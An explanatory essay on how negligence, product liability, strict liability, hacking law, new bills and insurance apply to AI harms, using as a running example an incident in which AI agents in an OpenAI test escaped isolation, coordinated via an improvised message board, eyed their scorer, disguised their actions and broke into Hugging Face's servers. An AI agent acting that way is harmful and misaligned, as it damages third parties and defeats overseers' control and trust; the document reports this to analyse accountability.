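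This kind of duty suits open-ended risks because it doesn't depend on a list of known harms. Its weakness is that when everyone shares a duty, everyone can easily wait for somebody else to act. Buddeberg acknowledges two obstacles: a few very powerful companies influence public debate, and many people seem to follow their own interests. But Buddeberg argues that the duty to oppose injustice doesn't depend mainly on the chance of success.

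The duty is easier to act on when it is tied to what each actor can do. After the accident at Flat 12A, the toolmaker can search its records for other wrong matches. The software company can warn its other customers, and the agency can ask which residents depend on electrical equipment. The developer can test whether its next model still accepts a near match. The neighbour can do much less and owes less, but may be the only person with a strong reason to keep asking whether the others have acted.

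## Who must pay under the law?

The neighbour in Flat 12A will probably also want somebody to pay for the week in hospital. A court can order a company to compensate a victim even if nobody there deserves moral blame, but the victim needs a legal rule that covers the case. The main options are negligence, product liability and strict liability. They differ in what the victim has to prove, and therefore in who bears the loss when a developer was careful or when nobody can prove it was careless.

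### Negligence

A person or company that causes harm by failing to take reasonable care is liable for negligence. The victim must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm is of a type that courts compensate. Courts excuse defendants from liability for some kinds of harm that nobody could have foreseen.

Hugging Face could prove parts of a negligence claim fairly easily. California law gives everyone a general duty to take ordinary care, so Hugging Face would not need a contract with OpenAI. To show a breach, it could point out that OpenAI's staff let the test continue after the alarm of 27 June. OpenAI could reply that it had isolated the test and that an unknown software flaw defeated the isolation. To show causation, Hugging Face could cite OpenAI's own finding that its current monitoring would have raised the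 alarm in time.

The type of harm is a bigger obstacle. Hugging Face had to rebuild servers and replace credentials, but nobody was hurt, and American courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses in negligence cases. In 2019 the California Supreme Court rejected claims by businesses that lost income because of a gas leak near Los Angeles, since the leak had not injured anyone at those businesses or damaged their property. Hugging Face could argue that the intruders damaged its servers, but courts disagree about whether altered data or software counts as damaged property. A patient injured when AI agents broke into a hospital would not face this obstacle.

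### Product liability

A company that sells a defective product may have to pay for the harm the product causes, even if the company was careful. The victim must show that the product was defective when it left the seller, and that the defect caused an injury or damaged other property. The defect can be in how the company made a particular item, in the design, or in the warnings.

Liability for a manufacturing defect, such as a cracked bottle in a good batch, doesn't depend on whether the manufacturer was careful. For a design defect, many American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable danger, which is close to asking whether the designer was careful. Copies of an AI model are normally identical, so most claims about AI concern design or warnings. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* points out that an AI system can also change after release. A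 chatbot that was safe at launch may become harmful after it takes in new data.

Product liability fits the Hugging Face incident poorly because OpenAI was testing a research prototype it had not sold to anyone, and the losses were mostly financial. A claim would be much stronger if a customer's AI agent had attacked a clinic and harmed a patient.

Lawyers often claim under several rules at once because they can't be sure which one a court will apply. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges a defective design and a failure to warn under strict product liability, and alleges both again under negligence. When Florida sued OpenAI over ChatGPT on 1 June, its ten claims included negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

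### Strict liability

Under strict liability, a defendant must pay for harm whether or not it took reasonable care. American courts apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. The victim must show that the activity is abnormally dangerous and that it caused the kind of harm that makes it so.

To qualify, an activity generally has to be uncommon and remain highly dangerous even when people take reasonable care. Few companies test AI agents that can attack software, so the test was uncommon. But OpenAI's finding about its current monitoring suggests that reasonable care would have removed much of the danger. That would help Hugging Face prove negligence but weaken a claim of this kind.

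Some people therefore want legislators to extend strict liability to AI. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, has drafted a model bill that would make developers of the most powerful systems strictly liable for catastrophic harm those systems cause. At a Senate hearing in September, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

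The law on animals offers an intermediate approach. Traditionally, the keeper of a tiger is strictly liable for any harm it does, while the keeper of a dog is strictly liable only after learning that the dog is dangerous. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a Harvard group's proposal to sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether they have an accountable owner. The proposal compares a city's advice chatbot to a Pomeranian, a system that prioritises emergency patients to a pit bull, open models that thousands of people have modified to foxes, and dangerous systems that nobody controls to wolves.

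The Hugging Face incident, which Farrar describes as one version of the wolf scenario, seems closer to a pit bull that slipped its lead, because OpenAI was identifiable as the owner and could switch the prototype off. If courts treated AI agents like dogs, OpenAI's liability in July would depend on what it already knew about its models. After July, it could hardly deny knowing they were dangerous.

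### A worked example

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed that omitting a precaution is negligent if the precaution costs less than the expected loss it would prevent. Suppose a test of an AI agent has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of damage, an expected loss of $10 million. A $2 million monitoring system would halve that chance and so reduce the expected loss by $5 million. Under Hand's rule, a developer that omits the system is negligent.

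The table assumes that a negligent developer has to pay for the whole loss.

| Rule and choice | Cost of monitoring | Expected compensation | Developer's total cost | Expected loss left with victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, no monitoring | $0 | $10 million | $10 million | $0 |
| Negligence, with monitoring | $2 million | $0 | $2 million | $5 million |
| Strict liability, no monitoring | $0 | $10 million | $10 million | $0 |
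| Strict liability, with monitoring | $2 million | $5 million | $7 million | $0 |

Under either rule, the developer saves money by installing the monitoring. The victims bear the remaining $5 million of expected loss under negligence, while the developer bears it under strict liability.

This difference can affect whether the developer runs the test. If the test is worth $6 million to the developer, under negligence it gains $4 million after paying for the monitoring, and goes ahead. But the victims' expected loss is $5 million, so the test does more harm than good. Under strict liability the developer would expect to lose $1 million and would cancel the test.

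Strict liability also gives the developer a reason to take precautions that no court would think of. Suppose one of its engineers realises that some extra training, costing $1 million, would cut the remaining chance of disaster from 0.5% to 0.3%, reducing the expected harm by $2 million. A strictly liable developer gains $1 million in expectation by doing the training, while a developer liable only for negligence saves money by skipping it if no judge or jury would know to ask for it. For open-ended risks this seems the best argument for strict liability, since a developer is much more likely than a court to notice a new danger.

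The main argument for negligence is that developers don't receive all the benefits of their work. If the test would also help other companies fix flaws, and those fixes were worth $3 million to them, running it would produce a net gain of $2 million. A strictly liable developer would still cancel it. Other developers can also learn from a negligence ruling what they should have done, because the court has to decide which precautions were reasonable. Under strict liability, the court can order payment without examining precautions.

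Victims can find negligence very hard to prove. In the example, monitoring would have prevented only half the disasters, and a victim must normally show that the missing precaution would more likely than not have prevented the harm. A 50% chance is not enough, so a careless developer might pay nothing. Records showing whether an alarm would have sounded could settle the matter, but the developer usually holds them. The Future of Life Institute argues that victims can't prove fault when a few developers keep their design, training and safety choices private.

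### Small firms and open models

Strict liability could help small companies that use other developers' models. According to the Future of Life Institute, developers of leading models use contracts to pass responsibility to smaller companies that can do little to test or fix the models. A law that made the developers strictly liable to victims, and stopped them from using contracts to pass on the cost, would protect the smaller companies.

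A start-up worth $3 million that trains its own model can't absorb an expected cost of $5 million, though a large developer easily can. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI With New Legal and Regulatory* (2025) argues that even a milder bill, based largely on reasonable care, would set back American AI and the economy. The institute's model bill avoids much of the danger to start-ups by covering only the most powerful systems and catastrophic harm.

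Open models are harder to deal with because the developer can't monitor the copies or switch them off, and earns little from them. Suppose publishing a model is worth $1 million to its developer and $50 million to everyone else, with an expected harm of $5 million. Publication would do far more good than harm, but a strictly liable developer would keep the model private. A complete exemption, however, would let a developer publish a model that is very good at hacking without worrying about the victims. Negligence seems a reasonable compromise, since a court could ask whether publishing that particular model was careful, given what the developer knew about it.

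### What a defendant has to foresee

A developer sued over an AI agent's strange behaviour may say that nobody could have predicted it. Courts often reject this excuse if the kind of harm was foreseeable, even if the exact way it happened was not.

The best-known British case is *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, from 1963. Post Office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended, with a tent over it and paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy went in to explore, and a lamp fell into the hole and caused an explosion that burned him badly. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided that the boy could recover compensation because anyone could have expected a child to get burned by a lamp, even though nobody could have expected an explosion.

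*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint et al., 2026) applies this principle to AI agents. Companies now know from published incidents that AI agents sometimes exceed their instructions and do things that nobody can reverse. The paper therefore treats an agent's unpredictability as part of the foreseeable risk, so a company can't use it as an excuse. In the Hugging Face incident, the improvised message board and the agents' interest in the scorer correspond to the explosion, while the burn corresponds to an AI agent breaking into a stranger's computers, which people in the industry had been forecasting.

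This makes it much easier for the law to cover open-ended risks, because a victim doesn't have to show that the developer had listed the exact outcome or foreseen how severe the harm would be. In the letting agency case, the neighbour wouldn't have to show that anybody had thought of an oxygen machine.

However, the result depends on how broadly a court describes the kind of harm. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing*, decided a year after *Hughes*, a lid fell into a vat of extremely hot liquid at a factory. People knew that a falling lid could splash someone, but nobody knew that the lid would react with the liquid and make it erupt. The eruption burned a worker, and the Court of Appeal refused compensation. If the court had described the kind of harm as "burns", the worker should have won, as the boy did in *Hughes*. A judge could describe the July attack as "unauthorised access to a computer",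 which was foreseeable, or as "a coordinated attack by hundreds of supposedly isolated AI agents", which was much less so.

The harm must also match the danger that made the defendant's conduct careless. In a standard American example, someone who hands a child a loaded gun is liable if the child shoots somebody, but not if the child drops it on someone's toe. A developer that carelessly skips its hacking tests would therefore not be liable for skipping them if the model gave a user bad medical advice.

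The principle can't help victims of an entirely new kind of harm, such as users slowly becoming less tolerant because of a chatbot's patience. The first victims may get no compensation, though later ones could argue that the harm was foreseeable.

Strict liability doesn't fully cover unforeseen kinds of harm either. In 1954 the Supreme Court of Washington State refused to apply it to blasting that had frightened mother mink on a farm into killing their young, because people regard blasting as dangerous for other reasons. In a 1994 case about a tannery's solvent that had polluted a water company's borehole, the House of Lords also refused compensation, because nobody could have foreseen that kind of damage at the time. A legislature that wants developers to pay for entirely unforeseen kinds of harm would have to say so explicitly.

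### Why hacking law fits badly

If a person had broken into Hugging Face, prosecutors could have used the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law. Its central offences are intentionally accessing a computer without permission and intentionally damaging one. Some penalties also cover reckless or accidental damage, but only if the access was intentional.

Nobody at OpenAI intended to access Hugging Face's computers. The AI agents pursued that access and sometimes disguised what they were doing, but they are not legal persons, so a court cannot convict them. A company can be guilty through its employees, but no employee seems to have had the necessary intent. Prosecutors might argue that staff deliberately avoided learning the truth after the alarm in June. Courts can treat such avoidance as knowledge, but prosecutors would have to show much more than that staff misread the alarm.

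Victims of hacking can also sue under the Act, but they too have to show that someone violated it. The Act excludes suits for the negligent design of software, so Hugging Face could not sue under it by arguing only that OpenAI had built or tested its models carelessly.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that AI agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). This is plausible if an AI agent breaks into a computer even though its developer and user both took reasonable care. A hacking charge would fail for lack of intent, a negligence claim would fail because no one was careless, and a court might not consider the activity dangerous enough for strict liability. OpenAI could still be liable for the July attack if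 it was careless, because negligence doesn't require intent.

### The law in California and Europe

Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law doesn't make a company liable when it took reasonable care, and defendants can still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable, whether their conduct caused it, and how much of the fault was somebody else's.

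The European Union has gone further with its revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026. It covers products that companies put on the market or into service after that date. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider how its ability to keep learning affects its safety.

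The law also helps victims prove that a product was defective. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence and presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that a defect is likely.

The directive still leaves a large gap for open-ended risks. A manufacturer can usually avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence for some products. The directive also compensates only individuals, for death, injury, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data that they don't use for work at all. It could cover a person if an AI agent destroyed their family photographs, but not a company like Hugging Face.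 Free open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside any commercial activity.

A separate AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped victims who sue for negligence. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had led to the AI system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. Businesses and other victims whom the product directive does not cover therefore still depend on each country's negligence law.

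### What courts have decided

Courts have been fairly willing to hold companies responsible for what their chatbots tell people. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a 2024 Canadian case in which Air Canada refused to honour a discount that its chatbot had promised a customer. The airline argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal sided with the customer and treated the chatbot's statements like anything else on the airline's website.

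In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for false statements in the AI summaries that appear above its search results. Google argued that users could check the answers and knew not to trust AI blindly. According to Schneier, the court rejected this argument and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities". Search engines have generally not been liable for other people's words in the pages they list, but these summaries are new text.

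Schneier combines an error rate of about 10% with more than five trillion searches a year to estimate that Google could be producing 16,000 false summaries every second. The real number must be lower because not every search produces a summary. If the ruling stands, it could still be very expensive for Google, and would give the company a strong reason to reduce errors or show fewer summaries.

Schneier argues more generally that the law should treat an AI agent as acting for whoever deploys it. Employers are already liable for employees' wrongs at work, and a company shouldn't be able to avoid that liability by replacing its staff with software. The argument is convincing when the deployer chose the AI agent and set its tasks. But a deployer may be unable to discover a fault that the developer trained into the model, so it should be able to recover some of the damages from the developer.

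In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the developer of a chatbot after her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to it, died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim go ahead, as UIC Law Library notes. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas the chatbot expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective and no appeal court reviewed the judge's reasoning.

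None of these cases involved an AI agent attacking a company with no connection to the agent's developer. The airline and Google chose to publish the statements, and the Florida boy was using the developer's own app.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, may be the first major test of how the law applies to the Hugging Face incident. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" on the grounds that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*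 (2026).

OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single the company out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the company also pointed to its published reports and stronger safeguards. If other developers do have the same problem, OpenAI's safeguards may have been normal for the industry, but courts can find a whole industry careless.

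The state accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and public nuisance, rather than negligence or product liability. It claims that OpenAI broke unfair competition law partly by misleading people about its safety practices, and that the company's testing is a public nuisance because it interferes with rights that a community shares. California cities and counties used public nuisance law against former makers of lead paint, who agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million.

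A nuisance claim suits open-ended risks in one respect. The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, so it doesn't have to wait until somebody is seriously injured. But it still has to persuade a judge that testing inside one company threatens a right shared by the public. Judges would also find it hard to write and supervise detailed safety rules, because they know less about the technology than a specialist regulator does.

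The fines are difficult to predict because they depend on how the court counts violations. The state wants $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it counted each of a million misled customers as a violation, the total would be $5 billion. The state has also asked the court to make OpenAI surrender any profits from the alleged violations and return money it obtained improperly. Neither of these remedies would necessarily compensate Hugging Face for its repairs.

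### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed three different ways to make AI companies liable. None of them is law.

| Proposal | Who would be liable | For what | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Mainly developers, and some deployers | Harm from defective AI systems | Largely reasonable care, with some strict liability |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley-Murphy) | Developers and operators | Hacking by AI agents | Reasonable safeguards for developers, knowledge of reckless harm for operators |
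| CLAIM Act draft (Trahan) | Developers | Harm that AI agents do, including to third parties | Strict liability |

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products and let people sue in federal court over defective designs, missing warnings and broken promises, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*. This would settle a question that *Garcia* left open. According to Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, a court could sometimes infer a defect without proof of a specific one, which would help when nobody can explain a model's behaviour.

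Deployers would be liable only if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it. Even then, they could ask the court to drop them from the case if the developer was available and solvent, according to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). These limits would protect small businesses, but also a large deployer that carelessly gave an ordinary AI agent too many permissions. The bill would let individuals, groups of individuals, and federal and state attorneys general sue. The committee's summary doesn't list companies among those who could sue, so Hugging Face might have to rely on an attorney general.

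The Hawley-Murphy bill deals with the gap in hacking law. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news article, reports that the bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Operators would be liable if they knew that their AI agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. Developers would be liable if they knew or should have known that the agent could hack, and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

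OpenAI knew that its models could hack, since it was measuring how well they did so. The dispute would therefore be about whether its safeguards were reasonable, much as in a negligence case. But Hugging Face might find it easier to recover its losses, because the existing Act counts the cost of investigating an intrusion and restoring systems as a loss. The bill would need to keep the ban on suits over negligent software design from blocking such claims.

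The bill's weakness is that it would apply the same standard to criminal charges. 葉 reports that Senator Chris Murphy said executives could face prison. Making a company pay because it should have known about a danger is reasonable, but prison usually requires something worse than carelessness. Hawley had described the plan to the public as one against "reckless design", according to Roll Call, and recklessness would be a fairer test for criminal charges.

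Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, a draft from October 2026, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. Of the three proposals, this one would do the most to close the gap that Weil describes. Hugging Face would have to prove only that OpenAI's AI agents caused a loss that the law covers, not that the monitoring was inadequate. The effect would depend largely on whether the law covers financial losses and unforeseen kinds of harm, and on how the final text treats open models and small developers.

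### Can lawsuits replace regulation?

The Trump administration has argued that existing liability law works better than new rules. In September the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (quoted by Stanciuc). David Sacks, the former AI czar, agrees.

Liability has an important advantage for open-ended risks, because legislators don't have to predict the harm. They can leave developers to look for dangers and courts to deal with whatever happens. Ohm told senators that the common law, which judges develop case by case, is "flexible and adaptable enough" to apply old principles to new situations. Deceptive trade practice law and state negligence law already give victims and governments some legal grounds to act. But Ohm also asked Congress to change existing law by introducing strict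 liability.

In 1984 the economist Steven Shavell argued that liability works better than regulation when companies know more about the risks than regulators do. AI companies do know more, but they may also be able to avoid being sued and may cause more harm than they can pay for, both of which favor regulation. The choice also depends on the relative costs of running courts and regulators.

In the worked example, whether a developer saves money by omitting the $2 million monitoring system depends on how likely victims are to win in court. If they always win, a developer without the system expects to pay $10 million. If they can identify the developer and prove their case only one time in six, it expects to pay about $1.7 million, so omitting the system is cheaper. The chance may be lower than one in six when the attacker is an AI agent whose owner nobody can identify. Hugging Face didn't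 know whose agents had attacked it when it shut them out.

Lawsuits are also slow and often end without a ruling. Garcia's son died in February 2024, and the case settled almost two years later with the main questions unanswered. Compensation can pay for new servers, but it can't reverse a death. A regulator can act before anyone is hurt, though it may ban something harmless.

Another option is to give immunity to companies that accept outside audits and disclose how they work, which ARI's *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) calls a "carrot". Immunity could encourage openness, but if OpenAI had passed an audit before July, Hugging Face might have had to bear the whole cost of the attack. It would be safer to protect audited companies from extra punishment while still making them compensate victims.

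The administration's claim that liability is better than new rules also depends on existing law making developers liable, which is often uncertain. Hacking law requires intent, which is missing, financial losses are hard to recover in negligence, and a research prototype may not count as a product. The administration can't fix these problems just by supporting lawsuits. By mid-November, its own task force was reportedly asking agencies to limit regulatory liability.

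Lawsuits would work better if developers had to keep secure records of what their AI agents do and show the relevant parts to anyone the agents harm. Victims could then find out whose agent it was and whether a missing precaution mattered. Safety standards would also help careful developers, because courts can treat compliance as evidence of reasonable care. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability could discourage companies from using AI agents at all if they have no practical way to manage or insure against the cost. Clear records would help insurers set a sensible price, which they can't do without knowing how often AI agents cause harm and what the harm costs.

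## What happens when the harm exceeds what anyone can pay?

A court can order a developer to pay for any amount of harm, but it can collect only what the developer and its insurers have. Lawyers and economists call a company judgment-proof if it could not pay in full for the harm it might cause.

### The judgment-proof problem

Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion loss. The expected loss to society is $10 billion. But the developer can't lose more than the $100 billion it is worth, so its expected loss is at most $1 billion, even under strict liability and with a court that never makes mistakes.

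The developer will therefore take too little care. A $2 billion safeguard that halved the chance of disaster would save society an expected $5 billion but save the developer only $0.5 billion, so the developer would do better without it.

| Loss if the disaster happens (1% chance) | Expected loss to society | Most the developer can expect to lose | Developer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | 100% |
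| $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | 100% |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $1 billion | 10% |
| $10 trillion | $100 billion | $1 billion | 1% |

Once the harm exceeds $100 billion, a worse disaster costs the developer nothing extra. These figures also overstate what the developer could pay, because much of an AI company's value rests on investors' expectations of future profits, which would probably collapse after a catastrophe.

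Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks whether AI companies could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Based on their finances in mid-2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily have paid, OpenAI and Anthropic might have needed more money from investors, and several start-ups would probably have gone bankrupt. Trout concludes that other problems, such as the race for market share and overconfident founders, do more to make AI companies careless than being unable to pay does, and doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash. That is plausible for a $20 billion accident, but even the largest companies would probably be unable to pay for a $1 trillion loss.

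Nobody can sue after human extinction, as law professor Gabriel Weil points out in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. A developer's expected liability for causing extinction is therefore zero.

### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

Stricter liability doesn't solve this problem unless somebody can pay. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), the model bill it drafted in July for US states, would make developers strictly liable for harm that reaches any of four thresholds:

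- 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness to 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of damage to property

Deaths, injuries and property damage can come from one event or add up over 12 months. The bill covers developers that have used more than 10²⁶ calculations in a training run, though the draft puts that figure in square brackets. Their models must also be able to work across at least two areas of human thinking and to cause harm on this scale. Deployers, users and universities would be liable under the bill only if they were developers or under a developer's control, but other laws would still apply to them.

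This would help victims of unforeseen harm, because a developer could not defend itself by showing that its model had acted unexpectedly. The rule for published model weights is narrower, covering only reasonably foreseeable catastrophes within five years of release.

But the bill doesn't require developers to hold insurance or any minimum funds, so the developer in the example would still expect to lose at most $1 billion. The bill does let victims collect the whole loss from any developer that helped to create the model. If two developers worth $100 billion each had built it together, victims could collect up to $200 billion, a fifth of the loss. Weil, replying to a reader, estimates that sharing liability would raise the most that victims could recover by less than ten times.

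Illinois legislators have considered the opposite approach, a bill that would limit developers' liability for harms of a similar size if they had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly (Tech Newsday, *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*, 2026). A developer that is careless but not reckless would then have even less to lose.

### Punitive damages for smaller harms

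Weil proposes making developers pay for catastrophic risks when their systems cause smaller harms. They would pay through punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation, usually to punish or deter. In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into joining, and some of them fall ill. The trial harms only a few people, but the same faults might have caused a catastrophe instead, so Weil would add punitive damages for that risk to the patients' compensation.

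Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the formula S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA), where S is one victim's punitive damages.

- N is the expected harm for which nobody could ever collect compensation. In the invented example, that is 1% of the $900 billion the developer could not pay, or $9 billion.
- CP/CT is the victim's own loss divided by all the harm for which the developer could expect to pay compensation. If the victim lost $10 million out of $1 billion, the share is 1%.
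- EP/EA measures how far precautions against this victim's injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk, compared with the average for all the injuries. For a typical injury it is 1.

This victim would get $10 million in compensation and $90 million in punitive damages. If precautions against this injury were only half as effective as average at preventing a catastrophe, the punitive damages would be $45 million. Across all the victims, the developer would expect to pay the full $9 billion. The $2 billion safeguard would now be worth buying, because it would save the developer about $5 billion.

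The method's biggest weakness is that it depends on smaller harms happening first. If they are certain to happen, courts need to award $9 billion in total. If there is only a one in ten chance that any happen, courts need to award $90 billion when they do, so that the developer's expected payment is still $9 billion. With a one in 100 chance, the sum is $900 billion, and the developer is judgment-proof again. Weil accepts that the proposal would not work well if key decision-makers expected these smaller harms to be rare.

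N is also very hard to estimate. Weil suggests testing, for each known route to catastrophe, whether the system could take it and whether it would. The total would be a lower bound because it leaves out unlisted routes, so a jury would still need some kind of catch-all. Juries would have to use what a reasonable person could have estimated when the developer trained or released the system. If one jury put the chance of disaster at 1% and another at 0.1%, their totals would differ by a factor of ten. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil replies that every policy on AI risk needs an estimate of harm that hasn't happened. That is true, but the estimate can be much rougher for a rule that developers must isolate dangerous tests than for a $9 billion bill.

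A developer might also learn to prevent small, embarrassing failures without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil responds by giving the last part of the formula a lot of weight, so that developers pay most for injuries whose prevention would also reduce the catastrophic risk. But that part is also hard to estimate.

American courts could not simply adopt the proposal. They award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that never occurred. Weil therefore thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make the change. The Supreme Court also said in 2003 that the Constitution will rarely allow punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation. The $90 million award is just within that limit, but when small harms are rare, the awards needed could far exceed it.

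### Compulsory insurance

Weil also suggests requiring developers to carry more insurance as their systems become more dangerous. A developer that underestimates the danger would then have to convince an insurer, whose own money is at stake, that the risk is low. For $20 billion of cover against a disaster with a 1% chance each year, the insurer would need a premium of at least $200 million a year. If a safeguard halved the chance, the premium could fall by about $100 million, which would give the developer a reason to install the safeguard before an accident happens.

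Insurers have improved safety in this way before. Fire insurance underwriters founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and its model codes still influence American building law.

Insurance can also make a company less careful, because the insurer will pay for its mistakes. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers try to limit it by inspecting their clients, making them pay part of each loss and refusing to cover careless companies.

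But $20 billion of cover would raise the money available in the example only from $100 billion to $120 billion, so the developer and its insurer would together bear $1.2 billion of the $10 billion expected loss. A private insurer also has no financial reason to charge for the risk of human extinction, since it would never have to pay a claim. Trout answers that some precautions against smaller catastrophes should also reduce the risk of extinction. This is probably true of better monitoring, but less clear for dangers that would give no warning.

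Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, favours requiring insurance only for catastrophes. A few major developers would buy this cover from one specialised insurer, which they would ideally own together. Each developer setting up its own insurer would not meet the requirement. A single insurer would have more information than several competing ones and would be less tempted to charge too little to win clients. However, if it overlooked a danger, there would be no other insurer to notice.

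### Why insurers find AI hard to cover

Insurers usually set prices from records of past losses. Car insurers have millions of crashes to study, but there are few recorded losses from AI, and a new model may behave differently from the models that caused them. Insurers also can't easily see which models a client uses or whether the client's safeguards work.

A single fault can also affect many clients at once. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, gives the example of an AI camera system that inspects goods on a production line. If somebody sets it up wrongly, it can pass a whole defective batch, leading to thousands of identical claims where there would have been one bad item.

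Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million this year. The expected total loss is $10 million. If the losses are independent, the total will exceed $20 million in fewer than one year in 500. Now suppose all the clients use the same AI model, and there is a 1% chance that a fault in it causes every one of them to lose $1 million this year. The expected total is still $10 million, but an insurer with $20 million in reserve now has a 1% chance of facing $1 billion in losses and failing.

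For an open-ended risk, insurers don't know the largest possible loss, so they can't tell how much money to hold. They can limit what they pay on each policy, but then someone else bears the rest of the loss. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, applies nine standard tests of whether insurers can cover a risk. It finds that generative AI clearly fails three: how often losses occur, how large they could be, and whether insurers know enough about their clients.

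### Exclusions and new policies

Until recently most business policies didn't mention AI, so insurers often covered AI losses without pricing them. This "silent AI" cover is now disappearing. In January 2026 Verisk, a company that drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions. According to Verisk's descriptions in Jergler (2026), *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, the broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. The second applies only to personal and advertising injury, and the third to injury or damage under cover for products and completed work.

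Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes a very wide definition of generative AI, which includes any trained system that can "create content or responses". If the letting agency's policy had the broadest exclusion, its insurer might refuse to pay for the neighbour's week in hospital. The agency could reply that the toolmaker's search caused the injury, and a court would have to decide. The exclusion would not end the agency's liability, but it would remove money that could have paid the neighbour.

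The insurer Berkley has gone further, with an exclusion that covers "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI, according to National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*. Berkley designed it for policies that protect directors, professionals and people who manage others' money. More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to CSIS, which also cites a report that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. Approval lets an insurer use an exclusion but doesn't require it to. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

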